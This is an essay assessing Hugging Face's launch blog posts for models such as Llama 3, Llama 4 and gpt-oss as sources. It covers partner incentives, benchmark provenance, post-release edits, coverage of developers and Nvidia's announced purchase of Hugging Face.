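The study is good evidence about the risk that gpt-oss added in August 2025, though OpenAI was assessing its own product and attackers may since have found better training methods. It covers only extreme misuse, so a company that wants to know whether gpt-oss will give its customers bad medical advice, or reveal what another customer wrote, has to test that itself.

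## Judging the post as a source: what a launch partner knows and gains

Hugging Face is a launch partner of the developers whose models it covers in these posts, and it works with them before release so that the models run on its products on the first day. Its staff therefore know more about a new model than almost anyone else outside the developer, but they also have reasons to want the launch to go well.

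### What the partners do together

Engineers can't prepare code for a model they haven't seen, so the developer has to share the design, and usually the weights, in advance. Hugging Face staff tested saved versions of Gemma 4's weights before Google released the model, and Hugging Face says it worked with Google on Gemma for months. For Llama 3, Hugging Face thanked thirteen Meta employees by name.

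Hugging Face supported Llama 4 in both its transformers library and Text Generation Inference, its software for serving a model to many users. It also put the files on Xet, its storage system, which saves space by storing shared data only once. Hugging Face reported in the post that this removed about 25 per cent of the data, so the launch also demonstrated its own product.

OpenAI relied on Hugging Face for part of its launch. The official demo site for gpt-oss ran on the same infrastructure as Hugging Face's Inference Providers service, and Hugging Face credits six people from commercial partnerships and two from its legal team. It doesn't disclose whether OpenAI paid for any of this.

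Hugging Face says its role is to "enable the community to use these models effectively", which describes the posts fairly. A reviewer has a different job and would sometimes advise readers to choose another model, which the Llama 3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss posts never do.

### What Hugging Face sells

The posts promote paid services alongside free software. The Llama 3 post recommends Google Cloud, Amazon SageMaker and Inference Endpoints, which runs a model on machines the customer rents through Hugging Face. The gpt-oss post covers Inference Providers, Microsoft's Azure and Dell. Neither post gives a price. Cloud services are Hugging Face's main source of revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), so a popular model can bring in money even though the download is free.

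Some of the partners are also investors. Google and Amazon invested in Hugging Face's $235 million funding round in 2023, according to ITPro's *AI gold rush continues as Hugging Face snags $235 million from IBM*. The following year, the Llama 3 post directed readers to both companies' clouds without mentioning that they owned part of Hugging Face. Google's ties are especially close because it is an investor, a cloud partner and the developer of Gemma.

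There is little sign that these investments changed what Hugging Face wrote about the models. ITPro doesn't name Meta among the investors, yet Hugging Face welcomed Llama as warmly as it did Gemma. The posts also give free local options plenty of space. The partnership itself is probably a bigger influence, since a company that criticised a model on release day might not get early access to the next one.

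### What the authors could check

The strongest reason to trust the posts is that their writers have run the models. They needed to know the memory use, library versions and message format for their own work, and any reader with the right hardware can check these details. They also sometimes state the limits of their testing. For example, Hugging Face specifies that it had tried the fast attention routine for gpt-oss on Hopper cards with PyTorch 2.7 and 2.8.

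The sample code is less reliable than the libraries behind it. Besides the errors that readers reported, the command for starting the Llama 4 script uses the option `nproc-per-instance`, which the launching program doesn't have. The gpt-oss post uses the correct option, `nproc_per_node`.

Hugging Face also admits gaps in its knowledge and testing. In the Llama 3 post, it writes that "we don't know the exact details of the training mix" and that it can only guess why the model improved. It used the settings in Meta's code to control the randomness of the answers, and says it hadn't had time for extensive tests. In the Llama 4 post, it calls its account of the design "what we know so far" because Meta hadn't yet published a technical report.

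Elsewhere, the same posts repeat the developer's information without attributing it. The Llama 4 post gives the training data as up to 40 trillion tokens in 200 languages. Nobody can count those tokens by examining the weights, so the figure must have come from Meta. Readers can test other statements by asking whether an engineer with the files and a GPU could have checked them, as one could with memory use.

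The praise in these posts is little help in choosing a model. Hugging Face called Llama 4 "a significant leap forward" on the day it came out, and before most developers had tried the gpt-oss models, it predicted they would be "long-lived, inspiring and impactful".

### Benchmark scores

Scores need more care, because some are Hugging Face's own measurements and others come from the developer.

| Scores | Who ran the tests | Compared with | Help with repeating them |
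|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Hugging Face | Models from several developers | Link to the public leaderboard |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Older Llama models | None |
| gpt-oss, chart | OpenAI | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | None |
| gpt-oss-20b, two scores | Hugging Face | Nothing | Full command |

Both sets of developers' scores compare the new model only with the same developer's other models. That helps someone upgrading from Llama 3.1 but not someone choosing between Llama and Qwen. The Llama 3 scores do allow comparison across developers because they come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face ran the same tests on everyone's models. The company retired that leaderboard in March 2025, a few weeks before Llama 4 was released.

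For Llama 4, Hugging Face wrote that "evaluation results confirm the strength of these models" and gave no source for the results. The same figures are in Meta's model card, with the same technical labels, such as "macro_avg/acc_char". "Confirm" was a poor word because it suggests an independent evaluation. For gpt-oss, Hugging Face at least put OpenAI's name under the chart.

The tables also don't fully support Hugging Face's claim that the models significantly outperform "predecessors like Llama 3.1 405B". This is broadly true of Maverick. But the base version of Scout, before its training as an assistant, scored lower than Llama 3.1 405B on all five text tests in the table. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 79.6 against 85.2. The instruction-tuned version of Scout beat the older model on three of four text tests. These are still good results for a model with about a quarter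 as many parameters, but a reader who relied on Hugging Face's claim would expect too much of Scout's base version.

Another of Meta's Llama 4 scores caused a public dispute. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

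The LMArena dispute shows that a developer's score may belong to a different model from the one on the Hub. Hugging Face was in a good position to catch such a mismatch, because it had the downloadable files and could have run a few of the tests itself. Its post doesn't use the LMArena score, and the dispute doesn't show that the figures in the post's tables are wrong.

Hugging Face's gpt-oss post gives a complete command for testing gpt-oss-20b with lighteval, the company's evaluation program, so readers can try to reproduce the model's IFEval and AIME25 scores. The command sets the randomness of the answers, limits each answer to 16,384 tokens and removes the reasoning before scoring. It doesn't set the reasoning effort, which defaults to "medium" according to the post, so the scores may not hold for someone who chooses "high".

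The scores are less certain than their published margins may suggest. On AIME25, the model solved nineteen of the thirty problems, or 63.3 per cent. The usual formula for the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, gives √(0.633 × 0.367 ÷ 29), or about 0.089. The published margin of 8.9 points is therefore one standard error. A 95 per cent range extends about twice as far on each side, from roughly 46 to 81 per cent. A rival model that scored 70 per cent on the same problems would not be clearly better at mathematics.

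### Edits after release

The Llama 3 post is from April 2024, but its table is from later, since it includes Qwen 2 7B, which Alibaba released that June. Hugging Face probably replaced the other scores too. MPT-7B, an older model, has a score of 5.98, far less than random guessing would have earned on the leaderboard in April, when most of its tests were multiple choice. In June, Hugging Face moved to harder tests and a new scale, which the low scores fit.

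The edit did not favour Meta. In the current table, Llama 3 8B scores 13.41 and Qwen 2 7B, a model of similar size, scores 23.66. The current table is useful to someone choosing a model now, but misleading to anyone who wants to know what Hugging Face told readers at the launch.

The gpt-oss post has probably changed since release day too, because Hugging Face writes that the four-bit format was "originally available" on Nvidia's two newest families of GPUs "but now works on previous" ones.

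The web pages show the date of publication but not of later changes. Hugging Face keeps the text of its blog in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so readers can look up the changes themselves:

1. Click "Update on GitHub" beside the post's date.
2. Open the file's history, which lists every change with its date.
3. Open the last version from release day and compare it with the current one.

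This takes a few minutes and is worth doing before quoting a post as evidence of what a company knew when it adopted a model. For ordinary use, the current version is better because it may contain corrections.

### Which developers get a welcome

Of the ten main posts from 2023 to 2026, five are about Meta's models, two are about Google's, and Mistral AI, OpenAI and Alibaba have one each. Chinese developers therefore have one post in ten, a small share given how popular their models are on the Hub. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B became the Hub's most-liked model on 16 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), which links to its own report on the ranking. Hugging Face does cover Chinese developers. It published an article about DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April 2026, three weeks after it welcomed Gemma 4, and it welcomed Qwen 4 in December.

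The number of models a developer uploads doesn't explain which models get a post either. Nvidia has released more than 500 models on the Hub and describes itself as the largest contributor there, but none of the ten posts is about an Nvidia model. More likely, Hugging Face writes these posts when it expects a large audience and the developer cooperates early enough. A model without a post may be just as good, but its users may need more time to set it up, since Hugging Face may not have had the code ready in advance.

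### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, EconoTimes reported on 4 December. The purchase still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said Nvidia's recent leadership changes had not derailed the plan.

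The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department declined to comment, and an inquiry doesn't mean it will try to block the deal.

Hugging Face had previously guarded its independence. In 2025 it turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia had already owned a stake since 2023 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*). Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were also shareholders, so no single chip company controlled Hugging Face.

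Nvidia has promised that the Hub will stay neutral. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that the Hub would support models "from every model builder" and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) quotes Delangue describing the aim as an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team". *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks the promises, lists four, three of which appear in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The fourth, that Nvidia's chips will not be required, appears only in Huang's statement. Hub users have no obvious way to enforce any of them.

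Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face neutral. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argues that neutrality "retains the developers", and losing them would damage Nvidia's purchase. But Nvidia also has reasons to favour its own products. Fortune suggests that the Hub could help Nvidia find customers for unused cloud capacity, and the two companies already run a joint service for renting computing power, which they announced in Hugging Face's *Introducing Training Cluster as a Service*.

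The promises cover which models people can share and which chips they can use, but not what Hugging Face writes on its blog. If the deal goes through, a post introducing an Nvidia model will be an announcement by the model's owner, and the post's praise and scores will deserve no more weight than Nvidia's own advertising.

Posts about other developers' models will be harder to judge, because any favouritism could take the form of small choices about hardware. The gpt-oss post, which predates the deal, is a useful baseline. It mentions an Nvidia chip in its first paragraph and offers the fastest attention routine only for Nvidia cards, but it also has a section on AMD, in which Hugging Face promises better support later. Because AMD support already lagged before the deal, a similar delay in a later post would be weak evidence of favouritism. The evidence would be stronger if later posts dropped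 instructions for AMD or Google chips, or if their hosted options began sending users mainly to Nvidia's machines.

Early access could suffer as well. Google, which designs its own AI chips, and several developers that compete with Nvidia's open models might hesitate to give unreleased weights to a company that Nvidia owns. Hugging Face would then have less time to prepare code and test their models before release, even if its staff treated every developer alike.
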